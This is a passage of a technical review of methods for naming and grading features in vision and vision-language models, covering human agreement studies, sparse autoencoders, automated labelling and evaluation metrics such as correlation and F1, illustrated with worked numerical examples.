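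Since the chance level comes from the other features, alpha cannot measure agreement on a single feature. With only one feature, Dₒ and Dₑ count the same pairs, so alpha is undefined if everyone agrees and 0 otherwise. Liang and colleagues write that they computed agreement "on each feature", but a figure such as 0.69 must come from all 12 features together.

If the third group used about a dozen concepts equally often, Dₑ was roughly 0.93, and an alpha of 0.69 means that about 71% of the pairs matched. The seven unanimous features account for 58 of those 71 percentage points, so only about three pairs in ten matched on the other five features. That is the rate when three people write the same name and the other two each write something different. The alpha of 0.69 therefore averages complete agreement on most features with a bare majority, at best, on the rest.

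By the same arithmetic, the difference between 0.60 and 0.69 is small. When a feature goes from a three-to-two split to unanimity, as the material feature did, alpha rises by about 0.05, so two such changes would exceed the difference between the second group and the third. The two groups also contained different people, and Liang and colleagues give no margin of error for agreement, so the benefit of highlighting the additional examples is uncertain. Providing those examples at all raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.60, an increase much too large to depend on one or two features.

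### Grouping the names changes the score

In the invented table, "clothes", "t-shirts" and "things to wear" count as three different names. Most people would merge them, as Liang and colleagues did. But there is no obvious place to stop merging, and alpha depends on the choice:

| Grouping | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all names as written | 8/12 | 62/66 | 0.29 |
| Merge the three names for A into "clothes" | 5/12 | 59/66 | 0.53 |
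| Also merge "kitchen" with "bathroom" and "food" with "pizza" | 2/12 | 56/66 | 0.80 |
| Also merge "clothes" with "colours" | 2/12 | 47/66 | 0.77 |

Merging names raises alpha from 0.29 to 0.80 without changing anyone's answers. Merging can also lower alpha, as the last row shows. "Clothes" and "colours" are names for different features, so treating them as one concept removes no disagreement about any feature and only makes chance matches more common.

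Some of the 29 concepts in the MultiViz study are fairly narrow. "Kitchen", "bathroom" and "rooms in house" are separate, and so are "pizza" and "food". Liang and colleagues could probably have reported higher agreement by merging these, so they do not seem to have chosen the grouping to raise it. But they don't mention whether a second person repeated the sorting, or whether the sorter knew which group each name came from. Someone who expects the third group to agree may be quicker to treat two of its names as equivalent.

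Other concepts are broad. All names to do with colour went into one group, and "material question" went together with "material of object". This hides whether a feature depends on the text or the image. One feature might respond to the words "what colour" in a question and another to blue things in a photograph, but both could end up under "colours". If two people disagreed about which of these a feature responds to, they would still count as agreeing.

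Smaller decisions also affect the measured agreement. "None" is one of the 29 concepts, so two people who both failed to find a name count as a match. This is defensible because they agree that nothing fits, but it means that alpha doesn't measure only agreement on names. "Mirror" is missing from the list. If it was counted as "bathroom", two of the five different answers that the first group gave for the material feature count as a match.

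### Can agreement stand in for truth?

Liang and colleagues used agreement and confidence as a proxy for accuracy. They call it impressive that people agreed unanimously on seven features, given how many concepts people could have chosen.

Five people who write freely will hardly ever all choose "material" by accident, so what they saw must have had something to do with material. Disagreement is informative too. If two names are incompatible, at least one of them is wrong, and at most one or two of the first group's five answers for the material feature can be right. So when names are incompatible and few people agree, accuracy must be low.

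High agreement does not guarantee that a name is correct, because the five people in a group all looked at the same few examples. If those examples happen to share a property that the feature does not respond to, everyone is likely to name the feature after that property, as with the invented feature for household surfaces. Recruiting fifty people instead of five would not fix this if they all saw the same examples. If each person saw different examples of the feature, a name based on a coincidence in one set of three photographs would be less likely to come up again.

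The highlights are another shared source of error, because if LIME marks the wrong words for a feature, everyone in the group sees the same wrong words marked.

Confidence ratings have the same weakness. Participants said that highlights made them more confident when the highlights matched the concept they had in mind, but a highlight on "counter" fits "household objects" as well as "the material of a counter". The third group's average of 4.50 shows that they found the task easy. It is unknown whether confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones, because there was nothing to check them against.

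Finally, the result covers only 12 features from the penultimate layer of one model, LXMERT, on one dataset. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they chose these from the hundreds in that layer. If they chose features that are easier to interpret, agreement on the rest would be lower.

### Later studies with several people per feature

Few researchers have since asked several people to name the same feature independently. The closest recent case concerns DINOv2, a vision model that takes no text input. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's activations for photographs of birds. They picked two of the autoencoder's most active features and asked 21 people to name both. For each feature, participants saw five of the images that activated it most strongly, each divided into 16 squares marked as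 low, medium or high activation.

Most people recognised tree branches in one feature and water in the other. Chiaburu and colleagues do not report alpha, which would not mean much with only two features. They removed participants whose answers for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part", leaving 16 people. In the MultiViz study, such answers would have stayed in and lowered the agreement, unless several people had given the same one.

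The remaining answers varied more than "branches" and "water" suggest. For the first feature, one person wrote "tree branches", another wrote "background/tree", and a third mentioned the branches together with the area around the bird's body, which might relate to its habitat or size. For the second, some people mentioned the colour of the water and others its ripples and waves. Someone sorting these answers by hand could reasonably put nearly all of them into two groups and report almost perfect agreement.

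Chiaburu and colleagues then asked the same people to predict how active each feature would be in every square of ten new images. For "water", the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so some people predicted the feature very well and others poorly. If they had shared one understanding of it, their predictions should have been about equally good. For "branches", the average was 0.51 and the standard deviation 0.15. Six of the 20 images did not activate the feature, and only seven of the 16 people recognised this for all or nearly all of the six. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Part of the spread may come from how carefully people worked, as the survey took 25 minutes on average. But the link with detailed descriptions suggests that sorting names into broad concepts hides some differences in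 how well people understood the feature.

An earlier study, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), collected names for many more features. It derived 70 features from the penultimate layer of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. The features were chosen so that together they reproduce which of three objects the network treats as the odd one out. Twelve people each labelled all 70. The paper shows their labels as word clouds, so nobody needs to decide whether "round" and "circular" are the same concept. A reader can see at a glance whether one label dominates, but a word cloud gives no number to compare with an alpha of 0.69.

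In other recent studies, people had an easier task than free naming. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), participants chose the best name for a set of highlighted images from a list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three people at a time judged which of two features had the more similar top images, without naming either. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations that a program had written for 40 features. Their ratings of plausibility agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (a chance-corrected measure for two raters) of 0.84. But agreeing that a given name is plausible is easier than arriving at the same name separately, and two different names for one feature can both be plausible.

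People can disagree a good deal even when they only have to sort features into a few categories. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), about eight people per feature looked at the 64 images on which it was highest and decided whether the images shared a meaning, a visual property, both or neither. Individual raters chose the majority answer 65% of the time. Two random halves of a feature's raters reached the same majority answer in only 57% of splits. Broad concept groups can hide this distinction between meaning and appearance. People may all see that a feature has to do with oranges and still differ on whether it responds to the fruit or to the colour.

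None of these studies has a set of features whose correct names are known. One way to get such a set is to construct artificial features. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders* does this with photographs in which annotators had already outlined 40 kinds of object part, such as a car's side mirror. It treats each outline as the activation of an imaginary neuron that responds to that part and nothing else, and it uses these neurons to test automatic naming methods. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead compare real features with concepts that people have already marked in the images. Artificial neurons would also suit a study with human participants. Five people could name each neuron from its top three examples, and the researchers could count how often a unanimous name was correct.

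## How do models name features, and how are the names graded?

In the MultiViz study, 15 people named 12 features. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, had 131,072 features to name, all from one layer of LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. At two minutes per feature, one person would need about 4,400 hours to name them all. Zhang and colleagues used a larger model to name them instead, as many researchers now do. Programs also grade the names, since people can check only a small sample.

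### Why single neurons are hard to name

More labour would not help with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues mention an older image classifier in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A common explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of neuron values. These directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons to represent lamps, wood and water. The directions could be (1, 0) for lamps, (−0.5, 0.87) for wood and (−0.5, −0.87) for water. The first neuron's value then depends on all three concepts, so its top-activating examples would be hard to interpret.

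The concepts are still recoverable. If a photograph contains only wood, at strength 2, the neurons have the values −1 and 1.74. Multiplying these values by the matching entries of each concept's direction and adding the products gives −1 for lamps, about 2 for wood and about −1 for water. Setting the negative results to zero leaves only wood, at a strength of about 2.

This works less well when several concepts are present at once. With lamps and wood both at strength 2, the neurons have the values 1 and 1.74, and the same calculation gives each a strength of only 1 instead of 2. Overlapping directions are therefore easiest to separate when few are active on any one input.

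### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions without any list of concepts. Let h be the activations of one layer for one image patch or word. The encoder converts h into a longer list a, whose entries are the new features, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from a:

a = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d a + b

Training adjusts the tables of weights W_e and W_d and the constants b and c so as to minimise, over many inputs,

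‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Zhang and colleagues used a variant called TopK, which needs no penalty because it keeps only the highest activations (they kept 256 per patch) and sets the rest to zero.

In the MultiViz study, people named features that were numbers LXMERT already computed just before its answer. An autoencoder's features come from a second network, which researchers train afterwards and can attach to any layer. In most layers, no single weight connects a feature to the answer "granite". The training objective doesn't include answers either, so a feature may represent wallpaper patterns that never affect what the model writes. But the feature has a separate activation for every patch or word, so researchers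 can see where in the photograph it is active without using LIME. Attention may already have moved information between patches, however.

An autoencoder also captures only part of the variation in a model's activations, so even perfect names for all its features would leave the rest undescribed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, autoencoders for CLIP captured 31.3% of the variation with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50.

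### Describing the images that activate a feature

Zhang and colleagues ran LLaVA-NeXT on 46,684 images. For each feature, they averaged its activation over the 576 patches of each image and picked the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out all but the most active patches and prompted LLaVA-OV-72B, which is about nine times as large as LLaVA-NeXT, to describe what the visible parts had in common. It could leave the feature unnamed if it found no common pattern.

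This procedure can name anything that a model can recognise in a picture, including concepts that nobody thought to list. But averaging over all patches favours things that fill much of the image, so a feature for door handles may get its name from a few extreme close-ups. The method also considers only image patches, which don't show what the question is, so it could not have found "asks about material".

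To grade the names, Zhang and colleagues had a segmentation program mark the named thing in the same five images and compared the marked area with the area where the feature was active. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. The average score was 0.20, which for two areas of equal size means that a third of each lies inside the other. Names of materials scored highest, at 0.39, and names of colours lowest, at 0.10.

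A second grade was the CLIP score, which uses the CLIP model to measure how well a name fits an image. It averaged 23.6, compared with 18.2 when random images replaced the top ones. For colours, the difference was much smaller (20.3 against 19.6).

The overlap of 0.005 on random images is a very weak baseline. Each patch activates 256 of the 131,072 features, or 0.2%, so a typical feature is active almost nowhere in a random photograph, and even a correct name would produce very little overlap. A better comparison would have kept each feature's own top images but given it another feature's name.

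Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge each of 60 names against the highlighted regions. They accepted 75% on average, and between 60% and 95% depending on the kind of concept. GPT-4o accepted 89% in a sample of 600, so it may be more lenient, though the samples differed. Both figures measure whether a name is plausible for images that the labelling model had already used, which is an easier test than whether the name predicts where the feature will be active in new images.

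### Taking the name from a vocabulary

CLIP computes the same set of features for images and text, so a more direct way to name a feature is to run the model on a long list of words and see which ones activate the feature most. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this with 98,619 English words.

The method requires features that respond to both text and images. Qin and colleagues report that when earlier researchers trained autoencoders on ordinary CLIP, most features responded to only one of the two. Qin's team therefore trained a new CLIP model with 55,296 output features and a ReLU after the last layer. Fewer than 0.5% of the features were active on a typical input, and most features responded to both text and images.

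Qin and colleagues compared each feature's top words with its top images and report that the two matched for most features, but they give no accuracy figure for the names. One feature responds most strongly to words and pictures related to David Beckham. Another responds to images of British banknotes, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly city names. The city names alone would suggest a feature for places, and "British" is clear only from the words and images together. A third responds to both dog rose flowers and rose hips.

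A ranked list of words can show when a single name would be too narrow. In the invented example of a feature for dark, glossy surfaces, "granite" might come first, but "piano" would probably be close behind, so a reader would see that "granite" is too narrow. However, a list of single words can't express a relation such as "a cup to the left of a plate". The method also doesn't help with an existing model whose features respond only to images.

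### Comparing with similar images that do not activate the feature

Top-activating examples often share more than one property. If a feature responds to cartons and many of its top images show cats sitting in cartons, a labelling model may well name it "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* by adding counterexamples. For each top image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image on which the feature's activation is below its average. For a cat in a carton, that might be a cat on a sofa.

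They use the counterexamples twice. First, a labelling model receives both the examples and the counterexamples and describes what is present only in the examples. For 200 features with three proposed names each, this raised the number of different names from 390 to 529, so the model repeated generic descriptions less often.

The second use is in choosing among the proposed names. Let p be CLIP's list of numbers for a top image and q the list for its counterexample, both scaled to length 1. Bouanani and colleagues subtract from p the part that it shares with q:

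v = p − γ(p · q)q

As a simplified example, let the first number stand for "carton" and the second for "cat". The cat in the carton is p = (0.6, 0.8) and the cat on the sofa is q = (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" has the larger number in p. The product p · q is 0.8, so the subtraction gives (0.6, 0) with γ = 1 and (0.6, 0.4) with γ = 0.5. In both results, "carton" has the larger number.

In one real case, methods that used only top images named a feature "spider" or "garden spider". The subtraction changed the name to "spider web", and pictures of spider webs did activate the feature more strongly.

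The subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the counterexamples were other animals in similar landscapes. Subtracting them removed much of the animal content, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for images of skin lesions, where top images and counterexamples had an average similarity of 0.96, so a full subtraction left little to name. Setting γ = 0.5 worked better there too.

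Bouanani and colleagues had an image generator draw each name, then graded the name by the feature's average activation on the drawings, as a percentage of its highest activation on real photographs. For the features of a TopK autoencoder, names made with the subtraction scored 62%, and names made by the same kind of method without it scored 54%. They also graded names by the correlation between a feature's activations on real photographs and the photographs' similarity to the name. A different method scored highest on this grade, one that fits names to all of a feature's activations instead of only the highest ones. The best naming method therefore depends partly on whether a name should describe what activates a feature most or how the feature behaves in general.

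*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns the drawing test into a naming method. A language model proposes a name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the name's score is the feature's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another name, and the process runs for ten rounds. One feature's name changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" this way.

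In tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a drawing of what a feature's name described activated the feature more than a random photograph did 97% of the time. This figure is so high partly because the method searches for names whose drawings activate the feature, and partly because random photographs usually activate it only weakly. The correlation between the features' activations on photographs and the photographs' similarity to the names averaged only about 0.08, though this was still higher than for the three rival methods.

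### Switching the feature on

All the methods so far infer a name from inputs that activate the feature. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead infer it from the feature's effect on the model's output. They give a vision-language model a plain white image, add the feature's direction to the activations at every position in the image encoder, and ask the model to describe the image. If the model describes thin, intertwining branches, that description becomes the feature's name. This method needs only one run of the model per feature and no collection of images.

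Steering can bring out a background that a labelling model would overlook. The labelling model named one feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images, while steering produced a description of branches and berries with no bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. When the labelling model received whole images with a heatmap of the activations, more than 40% of its names described animals where steering had described a background. The share was 6% to 8% when the images were masked to show only the active patches. Masking therefore prevents most of these errors without steering.

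Steering alone gave less accurate names than using top images with heatmaps. In the image encoder of Gemma 3, a drawing of the name activated the feature more than a random photograph did 67.5% of the time for names from steering, and 79.1% for names from the images. Combining the methods by adding the feature's direction while the model processes the top images raised this to 83.8%. Larger language models also gave better descriptions.

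Naming features by steering alone will probably produce some errors. A white image with the same direction added everywhere is unlike anything in the training data. The language model also has to describe the effect in words, and it may describe a subtle texture as a familiar object. Finally, a feature's effects may differ from what activates it. A later section covers whether steering can confirm a name found by another method.

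### Grading a name by classification

A name should distinguish inputs that activate the feature from inputs that do not. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-More, another model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o-mini received up to five of the image-question pairs that most strongly activated a feature and wrote one sentence about it, such as "this neuron activates for facing direction relations". It then received other pairs, some that activate the feature and some random ones, and marked those that fitted the sentence. Because GPT-4o-mini received the questions as well as the images, this method can find features that depend on the question.

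The grade is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked pairs that do activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating pairs that GPT-4o-mini marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five of ten pairs activate the feature, and the program marks four of these and one of the others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The sentence about facing directions scored 0.8, and one about things being on top of each other scored 0.7.

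These figures are less impressive than they look. If half of the pairs activate the feature, a program that marks every pair as activating it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Naghashyar and colleagues do not state what proportion of the pairs activate the feature, so it is unclear how much better a score of 0.7 is than marking every pair.

Random pairs also make the test lenient. Few questions in VQA 2.0 are about which way something faces, so the sentence would pass even if the feature responded to every question about position. Questions about "left of" and "behind" would be a harder and more useful test.

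### Grading a name by activation simulation

Classification treats a feature as either active or inactive, as did the predictions in Xu and colleagues' study of LLaVA's neurons. A language model can instead predict how active the feature is on a numerical scale. The grade is again a correlation, usually Pearson's.

Here is an invented example for the name "dark, glossy surface":

| Patch | True activation | Predicted | True minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
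|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite counter | 8 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Piano lid | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Varnished table | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Oven door | 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| White wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 | 20 |

The products add up to 46. The squared differences from the mean add up to 40 for the true activations and 68 for the predictions, so the correlation is 46 / √(40 × 68) = 0.88.

Correlation measures how well the predictions follow the pattern of the true activations, regardless of scale, so halving all the predictions would leave it at 0.88. It is undefined when all the true activations are the same, as when a feature is inactive on every test image, or when all the predictions are the same.

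### Simulating activations from captions

Bills and colleagues introduced this kind of grading for language models in 2023. Text is convenient because a program can read the same words that activated the feature. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method to image models by converting the images into text.

They divided each image into 16 squares and had LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square. For every feature, they took the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, an open language model from Google, received the descriptions of five of these images and the feature's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a one-sentence name for the feature. Gemma then received only this name and the descriptions of the other five top images and five random ones, and predicted the feature's activation in each of the 160 squares.

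For an autoencoder trained on bird photographs, Gemma described one feature as a response to greenery, especially the look of leaves and grass. The correlation between its predicted activations and the true ones was 0.76. Gemma often predicted 8 or 9 where the true activation was 5, and 0 where it was 1 or 2, but this exaggeration lowered the correlation only slightly because most of its high and low predictions matched high and low activations.

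Chiaburu and colleagues repeated the procedure for three vision models, three image collections and three kinds of autoencoder, with up to 200 features in each of the 27 combinations. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Most names therefore predicted the activations only roughly, and in some combinations hardly at all.

#### The comparison with people

To check the method, the researchers compared Gemma with the 16 people who had named the "branches" and "water" features. Gemma's predictions were better on average, even though it worked from captions and the people worked from the images. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.66 for "branches" and 0.88 for "water", compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for the people's predictions.

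Chiaburu and colleagues then scored Gemma and the participants on each image separately. Across 14 images, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma tended to predict the feature well on the same images as people did. The correlation excludes the six images that did not activate the feature. Gemma had correctly recognised that four of these did not activate it.

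The interval includes both weak and very strong correlations. It was also calculated as if the 14 images were independent, although they belong to only two features. Both Gemma and the participants did better on "water" than on "branches", so some of the correlation may reflect this one difference between the features. Data on more features would be needed to test whether the names Gemma scores highly are also the names that help people most.

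#### The shuffled captions

Gemma might also score well for reasons unrelated to the images, for instance by guessing a typical spread of activations. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the captions among the squares. For one combination of model, autoencoder and image collection, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The score therefore depends on matching each caption to the right square.

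The control does not show how much the name contributed. Half of the test images are top images for the feature, and someone could guess from the captions alone that squares with unusual or recurring content are active. Swapping the names between features while keeping the captions would measure the name's contribution. Xu and colleagues ran a related control for LLaVA, using names derived from random examples, and the scores for image neurons fell very little.

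#### What captions leave out

Chiaburu and colleagues warn that captions discard visual information. The most common words in Gemma's names were generic, and an error by the captioning model affects both the naming and the later prediction. A low score may therefore mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the captions omitted what activates it. A feature for the angle of a bird's beak could be clear to a person and still score near zero, because LLaVA was instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours in small squares.

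Larger language models did not solve the problem. The average score rose from 0.20 with a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma to 0.33 with four billion parameters, then levelled off, at 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. Scores would level off like this if the captions, or the features themselves, limited them.

The caveat mostly concerns low scores, but captions can also inflate a score. The same captioning model describes the images used for naming and those used for testing. If it labels every blurred green area "grass", the name "grass" will predict a feature for blurred green areas very well, and the mistake will go unnoticed until a person looks at the photographs. The captions were evidently good enough for "branches" and "water", since Gemma did better than people who had the images. But both features are easy to put into words and were among the most active. Chiaburu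 and colleagues point out that newer vision-language models could predict activations directly from the images, which would remove this source of error.

### Scoring a feature without a name

The monosemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. It needs no name. A separate vision model computes the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images, and the feature's activations aₙ are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The published formula for N images is

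MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images. Pairs on which the feature is strongly active count most.

People's judgements broadly agree with the score. In 1,000 comparisons of two features' top images, the majority judged the higher-scoring feature more uniform 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were almost equal and 94% when they were far apart. By this measure, autoencoder features are much more uniform than CLIP's original neurons. Visual features may be harder to separate than linguistic ones. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports average scores of 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text in one layer of a vision-language model.

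Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score and their simulation score do not track each other. The averages they publish for the 27 combinations have a correlation of about −0.33. Averaged by type of autoencoder, their results are as follows:

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Monosemanticity score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
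| Matching pursuit (adds features one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

A feature's monosemanticity score and its name's ability to predict activations are likely to disagree sometimes. A feature for stripes may be active on awnings, zebras and shirts. These images look very different, so the monosemanticity score is low, but "stripes" predicts the activations well. Conversely, a feature may be active on nearly identical photographs of kitchens while its name mentions the wrong part of them.

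The formula may explain much of the rest. Suppose there are 100 photographs, and a feature has an activation of 1 on ten photographs of koalas and 0 on the others. If each pair of koala photographs has a similarity of 0.9, the 90 ordered pairs add up to 81. The formula divides this by 100 × 99, giving a score of 0.008. A feature that is fully active on all 100 photographs, with an average similarity of 0.1, would score 0.1, twelve times as much. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs instead gives 0.9 for the koala feature and 0.1 for the other, which correctly ranks the koala feature higher.

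The original study reports a score of 0.9 for a real koala feature and scores of up to 1.00 for others. Features that are active on few images can reach such values only with the second kind of division, so the study presumably used it. Chiaburu and colleagues give a formula with the first kind, and their scores lie between 0.0004 and 0.106. In the table, the monosemanticity score falls as fewer features are active, as the first kind of division would cause. They also found that the original activations of DINOv2 scored higher than the autoencoder's features, the reverse of the earlier result for CLIP. The division could explain this too.

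They may well be right that no single score is sufficient, because the two scores treat a feature for stripes so differently. But the lack of correlation is weak evidence for this until someone recomputes the monosemanticity score with the other division and compares the two scores for each feature, rather than their averages over whole autoencoders.

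## Does a name hold on inputs it was not drawn from?

Most naming methods start from the inputs in one dataset that activate a feature most strongly. A name can fit all of those inputs and still be wrong for others. Researchers first documented this problem thoroughly in a language model, several years before most of the naming methods above existed.

### One neuron, three names

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studies BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Like LXMERT, BERT sums up its input in a list of 768 numbers. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most.

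For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, people took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A reader could clearly name the neuron from any one of these datasets, but none of the three names would fit the top sentences from the other two.

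Like neuron 221, other neurons often showed different patterns on different datasets. The average was 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets.

The annotators also read top sentences for random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights. Both found a pattern in 82% of these directions. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature means anything, since a random direction looks just as meaningful.

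### Where the patterns come from

BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so we can picture sentences as points on a map, with similar ones close together. A neuron's activation measures how far a sentence lies in one direction, say east. The sentences in a dataset that activate the neuron most are the ones at the dataset's eastern edge. They often lie close together, so they share a topic. Another dataset covers a different part of the map, so the sentences at its eastern edge are different and may share a different topic.

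Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupy separate regions. Where annotators had seen a pattern, the similarity among the top sentences was closer to that of near neighbours. The results also depended on the annotators, some of whom reported almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

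More top examples from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem. Participants in the MultiViz study saw three per feature, but the BERT annotators saw ten and still found a convincing pattern. Top examples also leave out inputs that fit the name but do not activate the feature. Suppose 400 of 20,000 questions ask about material, and a feature is high on only 40 of those 400. Its top three examples may all ask about material. The three lowest examples, which some participants also saw, would probably be about something else, because 98% of the questions are not about material. Participants would then see none of the 360 questions about material that leave the feature inactive.

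Some patterns hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

A name that holds in only one dataset can still be useful there. Someone predicting LXMERT's answers to questions like those in VQA 2.0 doesn't need a name that also works for medical scans. But anyone who reports such a name should specify which inputs it covers, and the name has to hold for all of them, including those where the feature's activation is moderate or low.

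### Names that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates two common errors with a neuron that responds to pets. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a dog or a cat, and the neuron is active on exactly these. Forty of those 100 photographs show cats, and another 200 of the 1,000 show other animals.

| Name | Fits the photo, neuron active | Fits, inactive | Does not fit, active | Does not fit, inactive |
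|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| animal | 100 | 200 | 0 | 700 |
| cat | 40 | 0 | 60 | 900 |

"Animal" is too broad and "cat" is too narrow. Whether a grade detects this depends on how it combines the four counts:

| Name | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
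| cat | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it fits every photograph that activates the neuron, and "photograph" would have perfect recall for the same reason. "Cat" has perfect precision because every photograph it fits activates the neuron. Only the right name has the highest overlap (counted here in photographs instead of image area) and the highest correlation.

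### Which grades detect a wrong name?

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for grades. They used neurons whose correct name they knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, or for which they had found a well-fitting name. For the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the name's labels at random, as if the name were too narrow. For the extra-labels test, they labelled other inputs at random until the number of labels doubled, as if the name were too broad. A good grade should fall in both tests, and they counted any fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

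The table gives the share of neurons whose grade fell. One pair of columns covers the last layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes, and the other gives the average over eight sets of neurons from image and language models.

| Grade | ResNet-18: missing labels | ResNet-18: extra labels | Average: missing labels | Average: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.68% | 0.00% | 98.66% | 0.00% |
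| Precision | 48.13% | 98.85% | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | 0.00% | 100.00% | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| Difference in mean activation | 46.97% | 99.71% | 59.81% | 99.34% |
| F1 | 56.77% | 98.85% | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| Correlation | 99.14% | 99.42% | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 95.10% | 48.70% | 87.83% | 60.26% |

Figures near 50% mean that the grade rose about as often as it fell. Deleting random labels, for example, leaves precision roughly unchanged, with a small rise about as likely as a small fall.

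Accuracy has a different problem because it barely falls when the errors are limited to a rare class. Each class in ImageNet makes up 0.1% of the images. If a neuron recognises its class perfectly, deleting half of that class's labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005. Most images neither fit the name nor activate the neuron, and accuracy counts all of these as correct. Features of sparse autoencoders are often active just as rarely.

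Of the 18 grades that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed overall: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But F1 did poorly on the ResNet-18 layer. Unlike correlation, F1 requires choosing the activation above which a neuron counts as active, and a strict cut-off may explain the poor result. If only ten images count as active and the name fits 100, deleting half of the labels lowers the expected F1 only from 0.18 to about 0.17, and chance can easily hide a drop that small.

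In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate name and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0, scoring by correlation reached 0.88, by F1 0.81 and by recall 0.67.

These results make several of the grades in the previous section less reliable. The two people in Zhang and colleagues' study judged names against highlighted regions of the top images. This measures something close to recall, so a name that was much too broad could pass. Chiaburu and colleagues used correlation, but on five top images and five random ones, and in a sample this small correlation often misses names that are too broad. If a name fits one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs it is applied to adds one wrong label per 1,000 inputs, and a small random sample will usually contain none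 of them.

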